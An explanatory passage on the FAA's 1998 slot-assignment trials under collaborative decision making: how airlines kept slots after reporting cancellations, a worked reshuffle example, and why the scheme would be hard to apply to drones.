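In January 1998, the FAA began trials of new rules at San Francisco and Newark as part of the collaborative decision making programme. Under these rules, the FAA assigned slots by the published schedule, so an airline no longer lost its place by reporting a problem. An airline that cancelled a flight kept the slot and could use it for another of its planes. If none could arrive in time, the FAA moved other airlines' flights to earlier slots until one opened that the first airline could use.

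Suppose airline A cancels its noon arrival. Its next flight has a slot at 12:20 but could land as early as 12:10. If the noon slot goes to a rival, A gains nothing by reporting the cancellation. Under the new rules, airline B's flight moves from 12:05 to noon, airline C's from 12:10 to 12:05, and A's from 12:20 to 12:10. B and C save five minutes each, and A saves ten.

Airlines' reports of cancellations improved after the change. The programme also gave them a new data network and a shared view of expected traffic, so the slot rule may not account for all of the improvement.

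The airline rule would be hard to apply to drones. An airline's claim to a slot came from a schedule it had published long before the bad weather, so it could not invent a flight that morning to gain another slot. Most drone operators have no such schedule. If they earned a better slot by releasing a reservation, they would have a reason to make reservations just to release them. A regulator could base claims on the flights each operator made in previous months, but this would shut out new companies and encourage existing ones to fly empty drones.
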